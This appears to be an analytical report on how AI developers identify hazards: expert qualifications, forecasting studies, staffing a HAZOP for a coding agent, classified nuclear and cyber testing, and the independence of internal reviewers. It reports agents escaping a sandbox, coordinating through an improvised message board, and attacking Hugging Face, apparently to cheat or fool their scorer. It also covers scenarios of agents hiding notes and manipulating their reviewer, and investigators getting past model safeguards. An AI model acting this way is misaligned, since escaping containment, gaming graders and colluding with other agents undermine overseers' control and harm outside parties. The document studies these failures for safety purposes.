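Competence in testing is fairly easy to check. If two specialists test the same model on the same tasks and one gets much lower scores, that specialist has probably failed to bring out what the model can do. A reviewer can also ask whether other researchers use the specialist's test methods.

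Understanding how a model works is much harder. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed the hazards of three AI systems. The people involved consistently reported having little insight into, or control over, what the models had learned internally. Unlike the designer of a train door, who can explain how it might open on the wrong side, a model's developers may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Their knowledge can also go out of date quickly. Ziosi and colleagues write that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so fast.

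### Social harms

Social scientists can see harms that build up across many people. Suppose a company uses an AI model to sort job applications, and the model ranks people from one district slightly lower. No single rejection looks suspicious, but a researcher who studies discrimination would know to compare thousands of them.

Some researchers argue that affected people are a source of expertise. In STPA, the method that Mylius used, a loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is violated or disregarded. An artist knows better than an engineer whether a tool that imitates her style violates something she values. Rismani and colleagues add that people disagree about which outcomes of AI are harmful, whereas everybody agrees that an aircraft shouldn't crash. They recommend identifying losses through research with affected communities, as well as from existing taxonomies and regulations.

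I find a narrow version of this claim convincing, namely that affected people have special authority on what a harm is like and how it arises in daily life, just as the platform supervisor knew how passengers really board a train.

People affected by a system know less about what causes its harms. A rejected applicant, for example, knows about one rejection but can't see the pattern across thousands. Affected people also know most about harms that have already happened, so they may be less helpful with a system that nobody has used yet.

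No degree certifies this kind of knowledge, so a reviewer could instead ask whether the people consulted live with the consequences of the system, how the team chose them, and whether anything they raised changed the hazard list. How the team chose them matters because a company could easily invite only people who like its product. The Code lists interviews with lay people and community consultations among eight suggested ways to gather information, but a developer may choose others.

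### How well experts judge AI

Two studies have compared experts' expectations about AI and biology with what later happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

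The experts had recognized the hazard. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. But they expected to have years to prepare before AI reached that level.

Hong and colleagues then tested how AI affects beginners' performance in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models without their usual safety filters. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

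In a trial of whether AI improves wet lab skill, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Before anyone had these results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them, including experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

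| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Their largest error was expecting nearly a third of the beginners to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done something hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn. The ratio of their two medians suggests that they expected AI to make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters expected it to make success twice as likely. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 was plausible. The virologists may therefore have judged AI's contribution quite well. There were only 17 of them, so none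 of these comparisons is very reliable.

AI may still help beginners. The trial had so few successes that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025.

Experts underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other. The findings are compatible, because a model can answer a virologist's question correctly and still fail to get a beginner through the experiment. But since the experts erred in both directions, a team can't correct for such errors by making every estimate more pessimistic.

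A team can rely on domain experts to name hazards and explain how they arise, but it shouldn't drop a hazard because an expert thinks it is ten years away. Test results and a good forecaster can help estimate when a hazard will arise. But forecasters can't replace specialists, because the superforecasters were answering questions that other people had thought of.

### Qualifications in the EU Code

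The Code has fairly specific rules about the people who test models. A testing team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, so the rule covers composition as well as competence. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a test method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
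- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The allowance for new fields resembles the British defence rule that lets contractors rely on transferable competence. The team also needs enough time, and under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

Developers must usually bring in independent external evaluators too. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, must be skilled and experienced in testing models, and must have proper information security. If a developer searches early and still can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without external evaluators but must account for the extra uncertainty.

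These qualifications are easy to check, but a virologist with a doctorate would meet the first and might still expect 30% of beginners to succeed. A better rule might also require evidence that the person has previously judged AI systems well.

The rules on qualifications apply to testing. The Code's commitment on risk identification requires a "structured process" but names no qualifications for the people who carry it out. A developer could therefore employ excellent testers but give them an incomplete list of risks to test for.

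### Who carried out the published analyses

Mylius did his 2025 STPA study alone, although ten people reviewed it, including a co-author of the STPA handbook. He analyzed a hypothetical research agent that could read and write code and browse the web, and he examined in detail the hazard of the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, but no other hazard.

Besides the delayed shutdown, he described three ways this could happen. A bug could leave the agent's memory intact after a reset. The agent could hide notes to itself in ordinary files, so its plans survive the reset. Or it could win the trust of the person who checks its work and persuade them to approve something suspicious. These scenarios draw on software engineering, security and psychology, so one analyst with a good method can identify a wide range of hazards.

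But Mylius worked from a written scenario, with no engineer to tell him that the real file system worked differently. He recommends a trial on a real system, in which one or two analysts would question the people who know that system and then have others review the results.

Rismani and colleagues worked on real systems in roughly this way. The lead author did each analysis, the co-authors reviewed it, and the information came from different people each time:

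| System | Sources of information | Social losses identified |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system for infections in premature babies | A meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper | Patient privacy |
| Automatic insulin injection | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Quality of life |
| Image generator for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including artists | Creativity, diversity and accessibility |

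The lead author consulted users most widely for the image generator, and that analysis lists the most social losses. This fits the claim that affected people are a source of expertise, but an image generator may simply have more social effects than an insulin pump. The insulin analysis also included patients' comfort and autonomy, even though its regular meetings were with researchers.

The analyses also found hazards that arise between groups of people. For example, the developers of an image model often use data that another team collected years earlier, and have no way to report problems back to that team. If a hospital requires doctors to follow a warning system, the system in effect controls the doctors it is supposed to advise. An update can also change a model's abilities but not its safeguards.

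An analyst who interviews people separately can consult far more of them than would fit in a HAZOP, but only the analyst hears everything they say. If an artist mentions something important and the analyst doesn't recognise it, it never reaches the list. A workshop makes this less likely, because a security engineer who would recognise it can be there to hear it. Nobody repeated any of these analyses with a different team, so it is unclear how much they missed.

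### Staffing a study of an agent

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that can browse the web and write and run code. A HAZOP team with all the relevant knowledge might look like this:

| Seat | What this person knows |
|---|---|
| Study leader | How to run a study, without having worked on the agent |
| Recorder | Enough about software to record the discussion correctly |
| Designer | How the model connects to the browser and the code |
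| User | How programmers at a customer's company really work |
| Machine-learning specialist | Why the model may behave differently outside tests |
| Operator | Who watches the agent and who can stop it |
| Security specialist | How attackers could use the agent or take it over |
| Biologist | Which tasks would help somebody make a pathogen |
| Chemist | Which tasks would help somebody make a poison |
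| Social scientist | Which harms build up across many people |
| Affected person | What it is like to deal with the agent's work, for example as a volunteer who has to check its code |

Hazard identification may need a biologist even when the system is a coding agent. NTI's *Risky Business* describes agents that use biological software and laboratory robots. It also describes cloud laboratories, whose customers don't need years of hands-on training. An agent that can write code and use websites could place an order with one of these laboratories.

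The team has eleven members, while the older HAZOP edition advised that teams should rarely exceed seven. The company could ask the leader to take notes, find one scientist who knows both biology and chemistry, and let the social scientist speak for affected people. Each change has a drawback, and the team would still have eight members.

One solution is to rotate the specialists. The leader, recorder, designer, user and machine-learning specialist attend every session, and the other six attend two at a time, so three sessions include them all. But only three of the fifteen possible pairs among those six would then attend a session together.

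Suppose the biologist and the security specialist come on different days. The security specialist explains that a web page could take over the agent, and the team records stolen passwords as the consequence. The biologist explains that the agent could order something dangerous from a laboratory, and the team decides to check that users are trustworthy. Nobody considers that a hostile web page could change a trustworthy user's order. The permanent members heard both specialists and might make the connection, but none of them is an expert in either field.

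The alternative is to study each domain separately and then have a panel combine the results. Each study can go deeper, because several biologists can correct one another. The panel would probably find the altered order if one list included "a web page takes over the agent" and another included "a dangerous order reaches a laboratory". If the security team wrote down only "stolen passwords", the panel might miss it too.

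Separate studies are more likely than rotation to miss a hazard that no team considers its own. Mylius gives the example of an agent that persuades the person checking its work. The machine-learning team might assume that this person is reliable, while the social-harms team thinks about manipulation of the public. Neither team would then list the problem, so it would be missing from the lists the panel combines. With rotation, the machine-learning specialist is always present and would discuss the problem with the operator.

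A safeguard in one domain can be a hazard in another. For example, the security specialist might recommend keeping a copy of everything the agent reads, which could include customers' medical records. If participants visit in rotation, an affected person who came before the security specialist would never hear about this. A panel that compared only the teams' hazards, and not their safeguards, would also miss it.

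The company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by running separate studies and then having the panel start from the agent's actions instead of the teams' lists. For each action, such as opening a page, saving a file or placing an order, the leader would ask every specialist what could go wrong and what they had assumed another team would cover. The seven panel members would be a leader who also takes notes, the designer, a user and one specialist from each of the four domains. The operator and the affected person would not be on the panel, so the company should show them the draft list and ask what is missing. At the English hospitals that studied antibiotics, a senior doctor who had not attended the meetings found several missing failures this way.

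## How can a team identify hazards when the threat knowledge is classified?

The company with the coding agent can hire a biologist or a security specialist for its panel, but it would struggle to find someone who can judge whether the agent could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Most of the people who know which answers would be dangerous work for governments, and the law forbids them to tell the company why. The company, in turn, may be unable to show a government its own secrets, such as its unreleased model and its customers' conversations.

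Suppose a weapons scientist does join the panel and notices that one sentence in the agent's answer to a physics question contains information found in no textbook. If she calls it dangerous, she tells everyone in the room that it is correct, which she may be required to keep secret, but if she says nothing, the hazard stays off the list.

### Classified and withheld information

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. US nuclear secrets have their own category, Restricted Data, which under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Most other information becomes classified only when an official decides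 to classify it, but on the usual reading of the Act, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists. A model could in principle work some of it out from public physics, and its developer wouldn't know it had.

People also withhold dangerous information that is legal to share. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of four AI platforms, each in under 12 hours, and assembled attack plans that the office judged largely viable. The office released its findings in November but withheld the prompts and methods. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI asked where the details in the plans came from. The office pointed to its methodology, but readers can't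 check that answer without the prompts.

Developers also withhold information that could help attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal report that contains such information, among other things. Testers sometimes keep questions secret because a model may do too well on those it saw in training. For this reason, the data company Scale AI held back the data for a 600-question chemistry test it built with a US government centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

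A developer can show withheld information to any outsider it trusts who signs a non-disclosure agreement. But signing one doesn't give anyone access to Restricted Data, so a developer needs a government's help to examine nuclear hazards properly.

### What the nuclear agency told Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models, which means trying to make them misbehave.

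The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level that it could share. These are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Neither the NNSA's secrets nor Anthropic's user data could be shared for testing, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA gave it. The NNSA then checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels.

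The indicators are a bit like guide words chosen by somebody else, because Anthropic's staff can apply them without knowing the classified information behind them. But the NNSA may have left a hazard off the list because it didn't think of it or couldn't describe it in a shareable form. The test prompts also came from the NNSA's examples, so they would probably miss the same hazard.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. On real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, and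 a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together cleared them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project "security theater". She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude, Anthropic's model, never had access to nuclear secrets. A model might still help by combining and explaining public material, but how much it helps has to be tested. Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not the NNSA red-teamers' findings, which would do the most to settle the dispute.

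In 2025, Anthropic said that the NNSA's evaluations were continuing. On a later page, Anthropic lists the classifier among its past projects with the Department of Energy and says it hopes to expand the partnership. It is therefore unclear how much of the NNSA's testing continues.

### Government testers in the US and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for a wider range of threats. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the centre, says its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government can take part and give feedback through the taskforce. The centre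 had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

This arrangement could give a testing team a better mix of experts than any developer could assemble alone, since a nuclear expert and a cyber expert from different agencies can examine the same model. Developers can also help these experts decide what to test by sharing internal information. Anthropic gave government testers in the US and Britain its safeguard designs, a list of known vulnerabilities, its rules on prohibited requests and direct access to classifier scores.

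In return, the developer gets feedback on its safeguards. A tester can usually report, without revealing any threat knowledge, that a filter fails when a user phrases a request in a certain way. A hazard identification team needs to know why an answer that no filter targets is dangerous, which is harder to explain without revealing that knowledge.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate process for cyber capabilities. It calls for a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

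Outsiders have learned less about government testing since then. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

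The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that this arrangement could lead the centre to change or tone down its findings. The centre still publishes guidance, and in October it issued voluntary practices with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

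Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In February 2025, the British government announced that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The developer's side of the exchange is better documented than what the agencies' staff see.

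The institute's access also depends on the US. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British testers might know about a threat that American testers have missed, but they can't test a model for it without access.

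### Three ways to organise the work

A developer could employ people with security clearances. They would know the model well and could tell the panel to add a hazard to the list, but they couldn't always explain why. Without the explanation, the designer couldn't reply that the agent lacks access to the necessary tool, and the biologist couldn't build on the remark. The company could hold a second HAZOP in a secure room, where everyone has a clearance and can speak freely. But the designer or the user might not have a clearance, and the team would then be missing someone it needs.

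Government testers could instead tell the developer only whether its model passed. This protects classified information better, but a developer that learns only that its model failed may fix the wrong thing, or block every question about nuclear physics, including those from students' coursework.

Even verdicts can reveal secrets if the developer collects enough of them. Each yes-or-no verdict can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty verdicts can pick out one possibility among about a million. A spy on the developer's staff could submit slightly altered versions of a dangerous answer and learn from the verdicts which detail matters. The testers therefore have to ration their verdicts, which leaves fewer for checking whether a fix worked.

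Another option is to put the sensitive hazards, tests and reasoning in a classified annex to the safety case, which only cleared reviewers may read. One advantage for a completeness claim is that a second expert can later reread the reasoning and notice what is missing. Somebody independent has to read the annex carefully, because otherwise it would be no better than the Nimrod reports that the adviser approved without reading.

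A reviewer cleared to read the annex could also help other readers judge the public part by stating whether the withheld information is material to its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for evaluators who work inside a developer and publish reports. The developer may redact sensitive information, but the evaluators state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions.

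Most developers would probably do best with both an annex and shareable indicators like the NNSA's. The annex preserves the reasoning, and engineers without clearances can act on the indicators.

### Declaring restrictions early

Before starting work, a reviewer needs to know which sections are closed. Clause 8.3.2 of the UK Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 already requires contractors to identify unavoidable restrictions on information needed for a safety audit, such as foreign export controls, and to tell the Ministry "at the earliest opportunity". Under the standard, the contractor, the independent safety auditor and the Ministry are expected to look for a way round the restriction together, often through a non-disclosure agreement.

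Suppose Eastern Doors makes a door for a military vehicle and buys the sensor abroad, under an export licence that bars the ISA from reading the sensor's software. If the company discloses this restriction at the start, the ISA can plan extra physical tests of the sensor, or the Ministry can ask the foreign government for permission. If the company waits until a month before delivery, the ISA has to choose between accepting the sensor on trust and delaying the project.

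Early warning would matter even more for a frontier model, because a security clearance can take months and the American framework gives the government access for up to 30 days. A developer that expects to rely on classified testing should tell its reviewer so at the start of development, so that the reviewer can find a cleared colleague or ask the developer to narrow its claim.

The clause fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the contractor knows what it is withholding. An AI developer may not know what a government agency left off a list of indicators, so it can declare that there may be a gap but can't describe it. Also, a defence contractor's customer is a government department, which can arrange a clearance for its own assessor. Most AI developers have no customer who could do this.

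### "A government team found no further hazard"

Imagine that the safety case for the coding agent contains this argument:

1. A government team with classified knowledge of nuclear and cyber threats tested the agent.
2. The team found no further hazard.
3. Therefore, the hazard list includes every nuclear and cyber hazard that matters.

The conclusion follows only if the team was looking for hazards that weren't on the list. A benchmark measures how well an agent does a fixed set of tasks, so it tests for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If it covers only cyber capabilities, as the one in the executive order does, it also doesn't support the nuclear half of the conclusion.

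The second step has a subtler problem. The developer knows only what the team reported, and secrecy rules may have stopped the team from reporting everything it found. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the list lacks a serious hazard, and the team has a 70% chance of finding such a hazard if it exists. If the team reports all its findings, hearing of no hazard lowers the 20% to about 7%:

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

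If the team can report only half of what it finds, the chance that it reports nothing about a real hazard rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Hearing nothing from the team then lowers the probability of a hazard from 20% to only about 14%.

The developer could ask the team to sign a statement that it has withheld no findings. A refusal would reveal that the team had found something, so some agencies might refuse all such requests. If an agency agrees, the statement removes much of the doubt about whether the team withheld anything.

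A reviewer without a clearance can still check a good deal:

| | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Whether the team had to search for new hazards, and in which fields | That any classified instructions didn't narrow the search |
| Access | Which version of the agent the team had, with which tools and safeguards | That the team made good use of them |
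| Time | How many people worked for how many days, and whether the agent changed afterwards | How they spent those days |
| Qualifications | The testers' fields, years of experience and previous work on AI | That they know about the threats that matter now |
| Result | The exact wording of the team's statement | That the statement leaves out nothing important |

The agency may refuse to name its testers, but it can usually describe their experience in general terms. That description is better evidence of their competence than the agency's name. For example, the Associated Press reports that the American centre has lost staff and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

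If the reviewer learns that two cyber specialists ran a benchmark for a week on an earlier version of the agent, they can reject the argument without anyone revealing classified information. If the remit, access, time and qualifications all look good, the reviewer can give the result some weight, but the safety case should still make a narrower claim, such as that a named agency searched for nuclear hazards in a particular version and reported none.

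### How much should stay secret?

The case for keeping the technical details secret is strong. A list of an AI model's most dangerous answers, with an expert's explanation of why each one works, could help an attacker, whereas it is safe to publish that a door sensor misses thin dog leads. Governments would also refuse to help if they expected developers to publish what they learned, and developers would then lose access to the people who understand these threats best.

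Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified cyber standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants the government to explain its decisions in public. Others quoted in the article think that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

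Much of what the US government has withheld seems to need less protection than weapons knowledge. Disclosing what a testing team had to look for, how long it had and what experience its members had could help reviewers while giving attackers very little. Whether to disclose exact thresholds is harder to decide, since a developer that knew them could tune a model to score just below them.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They could catch errors without making the details public, and the agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the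 government.

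## Can an AI laboratory's own staff be independent enough?

An outside tester sees only what the developer shares, and only while the agreement lasts. The developer's own employees can open any test result, but they depend on the developer for their pay. British defence and the European railways both accept in-house assessors under some conditions, so employment alone doesn't disqualify an assessor. To judge their independence, a reviewer also needs to know who the employees report to, what they stand to lose and who can overrule them.

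### Who reviews hazards inside the laboratories

OpenAI is the most useful example because it has described its internal bodies and later published a timeline of a hazard they did not stop.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a Preparedness team forecasts risks, runs evaluations and reports to a Safety Advisory Group. The group is made up of senior safety staff from across the company. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews and approves the threat models for the dangers OpenAI tracks most closely, so it effectively signs off on that part of the hazard list. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

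The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Peters reported in 2024 that the committee would have the authority to delay a launch and that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations. The committee would therefore hear about many hazards from the people whose decisions it checks.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a newer process in which staff carry out a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and the results "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording appears to make the group's review optional, so whoever chooses which results to send also decides which ones the group doesn't see.

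Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also kept the main decisions in-house. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils approved the company's response when a model came close to such a level. Anthropic's 2026 policy adds outside review in some cases.

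### How far away the reviewers are

The safety standard IEC 61508 calls for an independent person, department or organisation, depending on how severe the harm could be. OpenAI's framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For harm on that scale, the standard would call for an independent organisation.

The Safety Advisory Group is not an independent body, but its members could still count as independent people if they had no part in building the model under review. The board committee is further from the project, since directors don't work for the managers they oversee. However, it belongs to the same organisation and relies on those managers for information.

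A separate Preparedness team could count as an independent department, but OpenAI may no longer have one. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, divided its work among existing teams and described this as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding it. A reviewer could ask for the current organisation chart to check whether the people who assess a model now report to the manager who has to release it. If they do, they are no longer an independent department.

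Froome's two informal tests, whether staff are protected from pressure and whether thorough, probing work helps their careers, are harder to apply. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and presumably also influences its members' pay and promotion, so the group has little formal protection. The Boeing delegates who checked the 737 MAX were in a similar position.

The career test depends on what happens to people who report bad news, which companies rarely publish. A reviewer could ask for the last three recommendations that delayed a project and find out where the people who made them work now.

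### Shares, release dates and silence

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of her employer's shares and suspects that a new model has a serious hazard. If she reports it, the release will be delayed and the shares will lose 3% of their value, which costs her $60,000. She thinks that if she says nothing, there is a 1% chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless, so her expected loss is $20,000.

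If she cared only about money, she should stay silent unless she thought the chance of an accident was above 3%. The accident might cost other people billions of dollars, but her own loss can't exceed $2 million. Most people care about more than money, and someone who chose to work in safety probably cares a lot about the harm. The company could remove much of this conflict by paying its reviewers in cash.

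Release dates put pressure on the whole company. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. A rival's release could then weaken the position of an evaluator who had asked for more time. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared rules for developers, partly so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The proposal is sensible, and by making it OpenAI concedes that caution currently costs a company money.

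California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures help someone who knows of a grave danger and fears retaliation, but they do much less for an engineer who has noticed something odd in a test and isn't sure it matters. Hazard identification depends on people mentioning such things long before anyone could call them catastrophic.

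### Had anybody listed the Hugging Face hazard?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and the main model involved was a research prototype that it never planned to release.

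METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant them to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had listed part of this hazard more than a year earlier. The cybersecurity section of its 2025 framework warns that a model might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The engineers responsible for the test environment had also designed controls against unauthorised internet access.

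But the framework's lists of tracked and research categories contain no entry for separate agents that find each other and work together. The closest entry is for a model that colludes with the models overseeing it. OpenAI describes the coordination between agents as unexpected in its August technical report.

A HAZOP might have raised this hazard. The agents all downloaded software from the same shared store. A team could have applied the guide word AS WELL AS to "the agent downloads software" and asked what else an agent could do there, such as leave a note for another agent. The team could also have applied NO to "the task has a solution". The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way. But these questions are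 much easier to think of after the attack, so a HAZOP team might not have asked them.

OpenAI's staff didn't need to imagine the hazard, however, because they saw early versions of it:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
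| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the cyber test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared store | Staff rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same test | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

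The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the internal team's first observation. That was enough time to add "agents communicate through shared services" to the hazard list. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

### Why the warnings led nowhere

Poor team composition explains at least part of the failure. OpenAI acknowledges that recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in security, safety, alignment and the later stages of training. A security engineer who sees an agent scanning a network may treat it as a normal part of a hacking test, while an alignment researcher might worry more about why the agents were helping each other. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't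 know about the message board or appreciate its significance, although other staff had already seen it.

OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of the models its staff used for coding, and it admitted that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to Constantin. The board committee's power to delay launches wouldn't have helped either, because the hazard arose during a test.

OpenAI's published account doesn't suggest that anyone pressed the on-call staff to keep the test running, but nobody independent has examined whether anyone did. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and excluded the training incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that the outside analysis covered only a few days. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how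 its staff responded.

OpenAI and METR also explain the attack differently in their investigations. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This difference affects what belongs on the hazard list. If agents only want answers, a developer can keep the answers off the internet. If they want to know how the developer will grade them, they may attack any system that could contain that information.

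Outsiders might not have predicted the attack any better. One of METR's investigators called it "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and described what had surprised her. But outsiders can compare companies, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Someone who has seen similar cases elsewhere may recognise a pattern in a strange note that an employee who knows only about that one might dismiss.

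### What employees can do that outsiders can't

Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, although the agents often made mistakes. They had to return twice, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

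OpenAI's staff could search millions of records, including the model's training records. They found that during one training run the model had become more likely to probe its surroundings and had earned rewards for some of this probing. These findings explain how the hazard arose, which a developer needs to know to stop it from returning in the next model. An outsider who saw only the July transcripts couldn't have discovered this.

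Employees can also act quickly when something goes wrong, which an outside reviewer who visits twice a year can't do. Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

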